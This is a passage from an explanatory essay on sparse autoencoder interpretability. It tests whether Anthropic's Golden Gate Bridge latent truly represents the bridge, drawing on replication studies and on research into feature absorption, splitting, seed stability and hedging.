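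Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotators who see patterns too readily, but mainly to the geometry of the model's activity. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so those furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the theme for a given direction changes from one dataset to the next. The researchers advise testing a label on several datasets.

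The bridge latent is less vulnerable to this illusion than a BERT neuron. The rubric test covers activations of every strength. Templeton and colleagues also took the texts for the scores from the dictionary's training data, and the examples that readers can browse from two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl. Nor do top examples make every direction in Claude 3 Sonnet look meaningful. In several case studies, the researchers built a direction by subtracting the model's activity on one or two texts that lacked a concept from its activity on texts that contained it. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most.

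Top examples can still make a latent look narrower than it is. Suppose a latent for San Francisco landmarks activates at 1.0 on texts about the bridge and 0.7 on texts about Alcatraz. If the sample contains enough texts about the bridge, they will fill the top twenty, and the latent will look specific to the bridge. Scores at intermediate strengths would reveal the mistake, because Alcatraz would appear at 70% of the maximum. The published description places other landmarks among the weaker activations, which makes such a broad latent unlikely, but it doesn't give their exact strengths.

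### A replication in Llama 3.1

Outsiders cannot repeat the rubric test on Claude 3 Sonnet, but they can try the same steps on open models. In January 2026, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt did this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and a public set of sparse autoencoders called Llama Scope. Llama Scope has one autoencoder for each of the model's 32 layers, with 32,768 latents each. Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had labelled the latents.

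As their counterpart to the bridge latent, they chose a layer 18 latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a paragraph about a café, it was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and more strongly the more closely a word was related to coffee, though it missed some specialist terms such as "portafilter" and "crema". They then chose sixteen sentences, four for each level of Anthropic's rubric, and both the average and the maximum activation rose with each level. When they steered the model by strengthening the latent, it named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita.

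Ronge and colleagues started with texts and measured the activations, the reverse of the test at Anthropic, where Templeton and colleagues started with activations and asked what the texts were about. Ronge and colleagues' method can show that a latent fails to activate on relevant texts, but sixteen sentences are far too few to reveal what else activates it in ordinary text.

Other latents did not match their labels:

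| Label | What activated the latent |
|---|---|
| References to coffee (layer 29) | Words with the token "coff", including "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | Words containing "mor", such as "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The word "exposure", even in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
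| Climate change and its impacts | More than 96% of all tokens |

The paper takes its title from the first of these. When Ronge and colleagues strongly suppressed the latent and prompted the model with the start of a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin". This steering result is consistent with the latent's activations but not with its label.

They also found five latents in layer 18 whose labels all mentioned coffee. For each label they chose ten terms that should suit it especially well, such as "latte art" for café culture, and compared how active the five latents were on those terms. The matching latent was the most active for only two of the five sets, so the activations did not support the distinctions between the labels.

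These examples do not show that Anthropic mislabelled the bridge latent. Ronge and colleagues looked for failures and did not estimate how common they are. Each of their dictionaries has about a thousandth as many latents as Anthropic's largest, and they tested labels that a model wrote automatically, whereas Anthropic's researchers studied the bridge latent closely. The coffee latent whose activation rose steadily through the four levels of the rubric is more relevant. It was active on the word "coffee" whatever the surrounding words were, which shows that a latent for a family of words can pass this kind of test.

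Another latent, in layer 17, was more sensitive to the subject of the text. It was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". A similar test for the bridge latent would compare its activation on a word that has no connection with the bridge on its own, such as "it" in "we crossed it at sunset", between a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge and one about the Bay Bridge.

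### A "Golden Gate" latent in Gemma 2

A latent in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has a label much like the bridge latent's, but that label is probably a mistake. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of open models, lists four automatic labels for this latent, which is number 1566 of 16,384 in a dictionary for layer 20. The label from Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about references to the "Golden Gate" landmark in San Francisco. The labels from GPT-4o mini and two Gemini models are about the word "Golden" in the names of awards, sports teams and other things.

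The tokens that the latent makes more likely support the other three labels. They include "rod", "retriever" and the Arabic word for "gate", all of which can follow "golden", along with what look like fragments of code. The latent seems to mark the word "Golden" and help the model predict the next word. "Gate" is one possible next word, and a labelling model that saw mostly "Golden Gate" examples could easily mistake the Golden Gate for the latent's subject.

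Neuronpedia also lists the latent as active on 0.053% of tokens, which is about one in 1,900, or roughly once every three pages. The bridge comes up far less often than that, and the word "Golden" probably does too, so this latent may have many weak activations on unrelated text, as Huben believes the bridge latent does. The two latents differ in their strong activations, where the bridge latent's high scores rule out its being a latent for the word "Golden".

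## The same latent across languages and on images

Templeton and colleagues found that the bridge latent was active on Russian text about the bridge and on photographs of it. A latent for an English phrase should be inactive on both. Anthropic generalized from results like these, saying that such latents respond to images of a thing and to its name or description in many languages.

### Six sentences from Wikipedia

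The language check used only six sentences, the first from each of the Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek Wikipedia articles on the bridge. The researchers removed any English parentheticals, because such articles often give the English name in brackets. The bridge latent was strongly active on every sentence and had the highest average activation of any latent on each.

The sentences give the name in different ways. The Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese articles translate it. The Greek article spells the English sounds in Greek letters, and the Japanese and Korean articles give both a phonetic spelling and a translation. A latent that depended on particular letters or sounds would not activate on some of these, so the check rules out a detector of English words.

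The multilingual result does much less to separate the remaining readings. Each of the six sentences names the Golden Gate at least twice, once for the bridge and once for the strait beneath it, so a latent for that name in any language would also be active. Each also mentions San Francisco or California, and most call the structure a suspension bridge. A latent for San Francisco landmarks should be active on all six too.

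A latent can be active in several languages without standing for a particular thing. Two of the other latents active on the bridge's name seem to mark only the word "bridge", yet one is also active on the Russian word for it and the other on German names such as "Königin-Luise-Brücke".

Templeton and colleagues report no control for the multilingual result, but their paper contains a good model for one. Latent 1M/1013764 was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme code. To test whether it detected typing errors in general, the researchers put the same misspelling into ordinary English prose, where the latent was inactive. An equivalent control for the bridge latent would use the first sentence of the Wikipedia articles on Alcatraz and the Bay Bridge, in the same six languages. The Bay Bridge is the harder test because its article also opens with a bridge in San Francisco.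 The latent's weaker activations on other San Francisco landmarks suggest that it would be less active on these sentences, but we don't know by how much.

A later Claude model provides stronger evidence of shared concepts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found units for smallness and for opposites that were active in all three languages, and other units that determined the answer's language. When they replaced the units for smallness with units for heat, the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the prompt. This shows that the model uses the shared units, which the Wikipedia check does not show for the bridge latent. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific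 Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports latents specific to particular languages.

### A photograph of the bridge

Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images, and some latents were strongly active on almost any image, whatever it showed. To remove them, Templeton and colleagues used a picture of the singer Taylor Swift as a negative example and dropped every latent that was active on it. These were the most active of the remaining latents on a picture of the bridge:

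| Rank | Latent | What activates it in text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34M/31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 and 3 | 34M/25347244 and 34M/23363748 | Places and things in San Francisco, and San Francisco phone numbers |
| 4 | 34M/7417800 | Landmarks and nature trails |

Because of the filter, we can't say that the bridge latent was the most active one on this picture. But the filter was reasonable, because using a picture of a singer should remove latents for images in general and leave in any for water, hills or large structures, and the bridge latent was more active than any of those.

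The image result is more informative than the language check because the dictionary's training data contained no images. An encoder trained on text in several languages could in principle learn one direction for English mentions of the bridge and a separate one for Russian mentions, but it could not learn a separate direction for pictures. If an encoder fitted only to text gives a high value on a photograph, Claude 3 Sonnet itself must be producing vectors for the photograph that resemble, along this direction, its vectors for text about the bridge. The result also counts against the simplest reading of the latent as representing a phrase, since a picture need not contain the bridge's name.

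But the second- and third-ranked latents are active on anything related to San Francisco, including its phone numbers, and like the bridge latent, they are active on images as well as text. A latent for San Francisco landmarks would presumably be active on both too.

Another limitation is that the researchers picked their example images by hand, mainly from the free image library Wikimedia Commons. These images can show that the latent is active on the bridge, but not what else activates it. For example, another latent from the same dictionary, 34M/1385669, is active on text about backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. The images that activate it include hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. A reader who had seen only the text would probably have given it too narrow a label. Testing the bridge latent on pictures of the Bay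 Bridge, Alcatraz and Lisbon's red suspension bridge could show whether it is similarly broad.

Later research on open models has given mixed results on how much their representations of text and images overlap. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) examined LLaVA 1.5, a model that handles both, and compared the 1% of latents most active on pictures of an object with the 1% most active on text about it. The two sets overlapped for most of the objects examined, though this part of the work was exploratory.

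Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, were more cautious about a related model, LLaVA-Next. They trained dictionaries on text and images together at five layers and found that the model represents the two quite separately, with more sharing in deeper layers. They also tried to change the model's description of a picture by adding a direction to the image tokens. This worked when they computed the direction from other pictures. For example, the model described a photograph of hay bales as a picnic scene after they added a "pizza" direction. But directions computed from the corresponding words did no better than random ones.

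So a model may represent a concept in both text and images without being able to use one version in place of the other. LLaVA-Next is a small language model with an image encoder added afterwards, and Claude 3 Sonnet may combine text and images more thoroughly. But Templeton and colleagues did not test whether Claude 3 Sonnet relies on the bridge latent when it answers a question about a picture.

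Because a picture contains many things, it is also difficult to tell which of them activates a latent. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open model, and looked at which image patches activated each latent. One latent that seemed to be for a park bench was also active on the grass. In one middle layer, latents averaged 0.869 for text but only 0.492 for images on a score of how consistent each latent's inputs are. The scores improved when the training also encouraged each latent to cover one coherent region of the picture. It would help to know whether the bridge latent's active patches lie only on the towers and cables or also on the water and the hills behind.

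### Concept cells and CLIP

Neuroscientists have drawn the same inference about single neurons. In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from electrodes that doctors had implanted in patients with epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron fired in response to different photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, and also to a drawing of her and her written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

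Later recordings showed that these cells also reflect associations. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Matias Ison, Quian Quiroga and Itzhak Fried (2015) showed patients composite pictures of a familiar person at a famous place. Once the patients had learnt the pairing, some neurons that had responded to the person began to respond to the place too. Emanuela De Falco and colleagues (2016) found that when one neuron responded to several people or places, the patient tended to associate them.

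Gabriel Goh and colleagues found similar units in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), they describe a neuron that responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to spiders, and to pictures of the word "spider".

In both cases, a unit that responded to a thing's picture and its name also responded to related things. The researchers found this by presenting the related things, a step missing from the published checks on the bridge latent. The comparison shows that responding to both pictures and names is compatible with a good deal of association. It doesn't make the concept reading less likely than it was, and many neuroscientists still think that concept cells encode concepts.

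### When the latent should be active but isn't

The language and image checks both use obvious references to the bridge, so they provide little evidence about the latent's sensitivity, meaning how reliably it is active when the bridge comes up. Templeton and colleagues gave two reasons why sensitivity is hard to measure. First, it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, and anyone who sets out to write such text is likely to produce typical examples. Second, a latent may represent something narrower than its label, in which case it will be inactive on much of the text that fits the label. This second problem gets worse as concepts become more abstract. They offered the Wikipedia sentences only as a basic check.

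Two months later, three members of the same team tried to avoid the first problem by filtering existing text (Turner, Jermyn and Batson, 2024, *Measuring Feature Sensitivity Using Dataset Filtering*). For each of the original paper's four example latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the concept's relevance to 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then checked whether the latent was active anywhere in the highest-rated snippets. They could not test the bridge latent because too few snippets were about the bridge.

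The other three latents were inactive on most of the snippets where their concept was present, even when it was central. The brain sciences latent was inactive on a passage about the growth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system, and the tourist attractions latent was inactive on a description of Angkor Wat. Other latents were often active in these places. For example, one tended to be active near the word "brain" where the brain sciences latent was not. The researchers concluded that several latents may together represent a broad topic, and that a latent's activations can be related to a concept without fully representing it.

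The bridge latent might well do better, because a single bridge is a much narrower subject than neuroscience. But narrow latents can have gaps too. In *A is for Absorption*, published later in 2024, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues identified one cause, which they call feature absorption. They studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B that appeared to mark words starting with S. It was active on many such words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" correctly. A separate latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its decoder direction included some of the direction for "starts with S". Setting this second latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word, and the effect disappeared once the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

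The sparsity penalty causes it. Suppose that a model has a direction **p** for San Francisco landmarks and a perpendicular direction **c** for the bridge in particular, each of length one. Text about Alcatraz produces **p** (ignoring what is specific to Alcatraz), and text about the bridge produces **p** + **c**. Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct both vectors exactly:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
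|---|---|---|
| Landmark latent: encoder, decoder | **p**, **p** | **p** − **c**, **p** |
| Bridge latent: encoder, decoder | **c**, **c** | **c**, **p** + **c** |
| Total activation on Alcatraz text | 1 | 1 |
| Total activation on bridge text | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + √2 ≈ 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the landmark latent's encoder gives 1 − 1 = 0 on text about the bridge, so the latent is inactive there even though the bridge is the city's most famous landmark. The bridge latent adds the landmark direction instead. Training favours this dictionary because its penalty is lower and its reconstruction is no worse.

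The bridge latent may have absorbed a more general latent. It would then be active in the right places, but its decoder direction would contain something like "San Francisco landmark" as well as the bridge. There is some evidence against complete absorption, since one latent for landmarks was also active on the bridge's name and a different one on its picture. Alternatively, more specific latents may have absorbed part of the bridge latent. If the dictionary contains a latent for the building of the bridge in the 1930s, the bridge latent could be inactive on that subject while appearing to work perfectly on everything else. Six opening sentences from an encyclopedia would be very unlikely to reveal such a gap.

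Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. They consider their measure an underestimate because it counts a case only when the main latents are completely off and one other latent clearly takes over. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, reports that several latents often share the absorbed role. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended the test from first letters to families of concepts.

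In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without any label. For each latent, they collected 15 short texts that activated it and asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

The researchers applied this test to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check whether flaws in the new texts explained the low scores, the researchers mixed 62 texts that had not activated their latent with real examples and unrelated texts, and had people judge them blind. The judges rated 79% of the 62 texts indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83% of the real examples.

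Most interpretable latents therefore do fairly well, which suggests the bridge latent may too. But average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and the bridge latent comes from a dictionary with 34 million. Tian and colleagues also had to leave out any latent with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, which would almost certainly exclude a latent for one bridge.

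Tian and colleagues' averages look much better than the results for Anthropic's three latents because they measure whether a latent is active on text that resembles its own strongest examples. Anthropic's researchers measured whether it is active on text that fits a human label, which is more useful for choosing between the concept and association readings. The bridge latent's published top examples all name the bridge, so a model imitating them would probably write sentences that name it too. The latent could score 1.0 on those sentences and still be inactive on a novel whose characters cross "the bridge" to Marin County.

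## Nearby latents and dependence on the dictionary

Researchers can also study the bridge latent without running any text through Claude 3 Sonnet, by comparing its decoder direction with those of other latents. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{|\mathbf{d}_i|\,|\mathbf{d}_j|}$$

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, so it compares only their directions. In the invented four-latent dictionary used earlier, the bridge latent's decoder vector was (2, 0, 0) and the San Francisco latent's was (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their dot product is 1.2 and their lengths are 2 and 1, so their cosine is 0.6. The latent for the word "bridge" had the vector (0, 1, 0), so its cosine with the bridge latent is 0. A cosine of 0.6 would be very close in a real residual stream, where random directions have cosines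 near 0.

### The neighbourhood of the bridge latent

Templeton and colleagues looked for the bridge latent's nearest neighbours in all three of their dictionaries. Latents for particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio (a former army post at the southern end of the bridge), were close by. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, which are all at least partly in northern or central California, were further away. Latents for tourist regions abroad, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still. The researchers concluded that latents with closer decoder directions tend to represent more closely related concepts.

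In its post for general readers, Anthropic also listed nearby latents for Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film "Vertigo", which is set in San Francisco.

These neighbours are things that people mention along with the Golden Gate Bridge, and none of them is a bridge. Their order is mostly geographical. If the latent's direction were mainly one for famous bridges, we would expect the Brooklyn Bridge to be closer to it than Lake Tahoe. The list is some evidence against this version of the cluster reading, although the published neighbours are only a selection and another bridge may be nearby.

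The distances between latents do not help to decide whether this latent represents the bridge or San Francisco landmarks in general. A model that represents the bridge as a particular thing would probably also represent that it is in San Francisco and that tourists visit it. Alcatraz shares these properties, so the directions for the two would be close. A latent for the city's landmarks would also be close to Alcatraz, simply because Alcatraz is one of them. Either way, Yosemite would be further away and Skye further still.

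Dictionary training can also make two latents close. In the earlier example of absorption, the bridge latent absorbed a landmark latent, so its decoder vector was **p** + **c**, where **p** is the direction for San Francisco landmarks and **c** is the direction specific to the bridge. Similarly, an Alcatraz latent might have the decoder vector **p** + **a**. If **p**, **c** and **a** are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, the two decoder vectors have a dot product of 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. If the dictionary had a separate latent for **p** instead, the bridge and Alcatraz latents would have a cosine of 0, even though the model was the same.

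Closeness does not always reflect a shared subject either. The neighbourhood of an immunology latent, 1M/533737, includes a group of latents for legal and social immunity, well separated from the medical ones. Medical immunity has little in common with legal and social immunity except the word and the idea of protection.

Anthropic also published a two-dimensional map of the neighbourhood, made with UMAP, a program designed to flatten data with many dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. Such a map can't preserve most of the distances. For example, 10,000 perpendicular directions in a 10,000-dimensional space are all equally far apart, but at most three points on a flat page can be. Two latents that appear side by side are probably related, but the width of the gap between two groups means little.

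### Five latents on one token

The latents that are active together with the bridge latent provide better evidence about what it represents. Here again are the five that Templeton and colleagues found most active on the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge":

| Rank | Latent | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34M/31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 | 34M/17589304 | "Bridge" as a word, in English and other languages |
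| 3 | 34M/26596740 | Phrases that contain "Golden Gate" |
| 4 | 34M/21213725 | The part of a bridge's name that means "bridge" |
| 5 | 34M/27724527 | Famous landmarks, by name |

If the bridge latent only marked the phrase "Golden Gate", it would duplicate the nearby latent 34M/26596740, and if it marked famous landmarks in general, it would duplicate 34M/27724527. Training discourages two latents from representing the same thing, because the sparsity penalty adds to the loss for every active latent. The bridge latent therefore probably represents something that the other four do not, most likely the bridge itself.

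This argument is limited because the descriptions are short, and two latents with different descriptions may still overlap. None of the other four is specifically for San Francisco landmarks, so the list doesn't rule out that the bridge latent represents those landmarks, although latents for San Francisco places were active alongside it on the photograph. The bridge latent could also represent the full name "Golden Gate Bridge" while 34M/26596740 represents the shorter phrase.

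The list also makes it doubtful that Claude 3 Sonnet needs a separate direction for the bridge. Templeton and colleagues point out that several latents can together specify a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City. Similarly, "the name of a particular bridge" and "Golden Gate" are enough to identify the Golden Gate Bridge.

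A dictionary may still give such a combination its own latent, because this lowers the penalty. Suppose text about the bridge always activates four perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. Four separate latents would have a total activation of 4. A single latent pointing along the sum of the four directions would reconstruct the text equally well with an activation of only √4 = 2. If the dictionary has spare latents, training therefore favors using one for any combination that occurs often enough. So a latent specific to the bridge could exist even if the model itself represents only the parts.

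### Splitting and the frequency rule

Larger dictionaries divide subjects more finely, which is called feature splitting. A San Francisco latent in the smallest of Anthropic's dictionaries split into two latents in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest. Larger dictionaries also cover new subjects. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents near the bridge latent, but the smallest has nothing similar there.

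Templeton and colleagues found a simple rule for when a concept gets its own latent. They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), each named by a single, unambiguous word. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt ending with the concept's name and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept.

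They then compared the results with how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data. A dictionary was 50% likely to have a latent for a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

| Dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 1.0 million | Slightly below 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
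| 4M | 35% | 2.7 million | Slightly below 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34M | 65% | 11.7 million | Slightly below 1 in 11.7 million tokens |

In the largest dictionary, a subject that comes up once in 12 million tokens (roughly nine million words, or about a hundred novels) has about an even chance of having its own latent. The bridge is so famous that it probably comes up more often. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents for an even chance.

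Because of this rule, whether the dictionary has a latent for something is weak evidence of whether the model knows about it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. The dictionary's training text also affects which latents exist. In the discussion under *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, Huben's former co-author said that his team had trained a dictionary only on chess data, for a model also fine-tuned on chess, and that all the dictionary's latents were about chess. Anthropic trained its dictionaries on text similar to the model's own training data, so the researchers could not tell whether the rule depends on the dictionary's training text or the model's.

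In a larger dictionary, the bridge latent might split into several latents, for example for the bridge's construction, its appearances in films and its traffic. Such a split would not show that the current latent represents something other than the bridge. It would mean that there is one latent for the whole bridge partly because of the dictionary's size, and not only because of how Claude 3 Sonnet separates concepts.

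### Would another dictionary contain it?

Huben tried to measure how consistent Anthropic's dictionaries are. He took the 22 latents in the paper's list of safety-relevant latents that came from the smallest dictionary and looked for related ones in the largest. He found counterparts for 7. He matched "discussion of biological weapons / warfare" with "biological weapons, viruses, and bioweapons", for example, but found no match for "political revolution". He concluded that the method does not find a consistent set of latents, and that whether it finds an important one might depend on chance.

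A commenter objected that the list was not exhaustive and gave 80% odds that a search of the largest dictionary would find counterparts for at least some of the missing latents. Huben accepted that the list might be incomplete but replied that its neat pairs suggested a more systematic search.

The commenter's objection is strong, because a latent can be in the dictionary without being on a published list. Huben also matched descriptions rather than decoder directions, and some matches are loose. For example, he paired "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with "descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others". The true share could be well above or somewhat below 7 in 22.

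*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes more directly, using eight for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Its method, called stitching, inserts a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the added latent duplicates it.

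Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used decoder cosines as a guide. For GPT-2, adding latents whose cosine with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve that dictionary. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768. One of them was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of only about 0.3. Small dictionaries therefore miss some things entirely, as expected from the frequency rule. But this does not measure how many latents in a small dictionary disappear from a larger one, which is what Huben wanted to know.

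A dictionary's latents can also vary with its random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in another so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

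For Pythia 160M, a small open model, two dictionaries with 32,768 latents each shared only 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for the Pythia model and found that about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the latents that did not recur were still easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. So the bridge latent's clear label does not show that it would recur in a second training run.

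The evidence is mixed on whether the bridge latent would recur in a dictionary trained from a different seed. Anthropic used ReLU and a penalty on total activation, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds with that design than with TopK, a newer one that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents. Earlier work on small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and the least frequently active latents tended not to recur. Both findings are reasons for doubt here, because the bridge latent concerns a rare subject and its dictionary is 256 times as large as the one for Llama. Templeton and colleagues describe only one dictionary of each size, so their results can't show whether the latent would recur in a second run of the same size.

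*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures a latent's stability as the probability that it reappears in an independently trained dictionary. As the title indicates, individual latents may change from run to run even when the dictionaries reproduce the same subspaces (the sets of all vectors that groups of latent directions can produce in combination).

For example, suppose one dictionary has four perpendicular latents with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and another has (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). The second set is also perpendicular and spans the same four-dimensional space, but no latent in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.5 with any latent in the other, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count none of them as shared. Similarly, every run might recover the part of the residual stream that represents San Francisco,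 while only some runs have a single latent for the bridge.

Other researchers have tried to make the latents more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to letting the encoder and decoder weights vary independently, as they do in Anthropic's dictionaries. It reports that its training method significantly improves agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK dictionaries. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) applies Paulo and Belrose's matching test to dictionaries trained with a restriction on their weights.

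If the bridge latent recurred in most such runs, it would be harder to dismiss as an accident of training. But agreement alone would not show that Claude 3 Sonnet uses it, because a stricter method could lead every run to the same arbitrary solution. Runs can also agree simply because they started from the same weights, which is how *Aligned Training* explains the apparent stability of one earlier method.

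### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues also tested whether latents are basic units. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

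GPT-4o mini could often identify a latent from the descriptions of its meta-latents, picking the right one out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of smaller dictionaries, which suggests that some latents in larger dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones. The researchers give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary may have six latents, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because then only one latent has to be active at a time.

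A similar analysis might break the bridge latent down into bridges, San Francisco and famous landmarks. The latent could still represent the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge if it is active only when all these properties occur together, and many philosophers think that concepts have parts. The harder question is whether later layers of Claude 3 Sonnet use the combination as a unit. If they use "San Francisco" and "bridge" separately, the dictionary has given one label to two things that are separate in the model.

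The experiment does not show that this happens. The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the rest may include something specific to Einstein beyond his nationality and profession. Leask and colleagues tested two small models, with dictionaries smaller than Anthropic's.

### Latents that mix correlated concepts

A latent can also include parts of concepts other than its main subject. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) examines dictionaries with too few latents for all the concepts in a model. If two concepts tend to occur together, a latent in such a dictionary can often reduce the reconstruction error by including some of both instead of representing only one.

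Suppose a model has perpendicular unit-length directions for the bridge and for fog around it, but the dictionary has only one latent for the two. In one of the paper's toy cases, the main concept (here, the bridge) occurs alone 30% of the time and with the other concept 10% of the time. A latent for the bridge alone reconstructs bridge-only text perfectly but misses the fog when both occur, so its average squared error is 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. A latent that adds 0.3 times the fog direction to the bridge direction has an error of about 0.08 on bridge-only text and 0.45 when both occur. Its average error is 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.45, or about 0.07, so training favors the mixed latent.

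To look for this in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to dictionaries they had already trained on Gemma 2 2B and continued the training. If an old latent had included part of a concept that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. They compared this change with the change along random directions. Mixing was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested. In one case, a new latent represented style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most of that concept was one for "rel", code that links to such files.

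Anthropic's largest dictionary is far wider than any of these, which should reduce the problem. But Templeton and colleagues think they are probably still orders of magnitude short of finding everything in the model. If so, many concepts related to the bridge must share latents or go unrepresented. A penalty like Anthropic's can also prevent mixing if it is strong enough and the two concepts are only loosely correlated, but not when one concept occurs only with the other, as in the fog example.

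The number of latents allowed to be active at once also affects what they represent. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average. When they limited a dictionary to five active latents, its latents mixed correlated concepts. Its squared error was 2.73, while a dictionary with the correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88, so better reconstruction does not always mean a more faithful dictionary. Latents also included negative components of concepts that rarely occurred with their own, which complicates steering as well.

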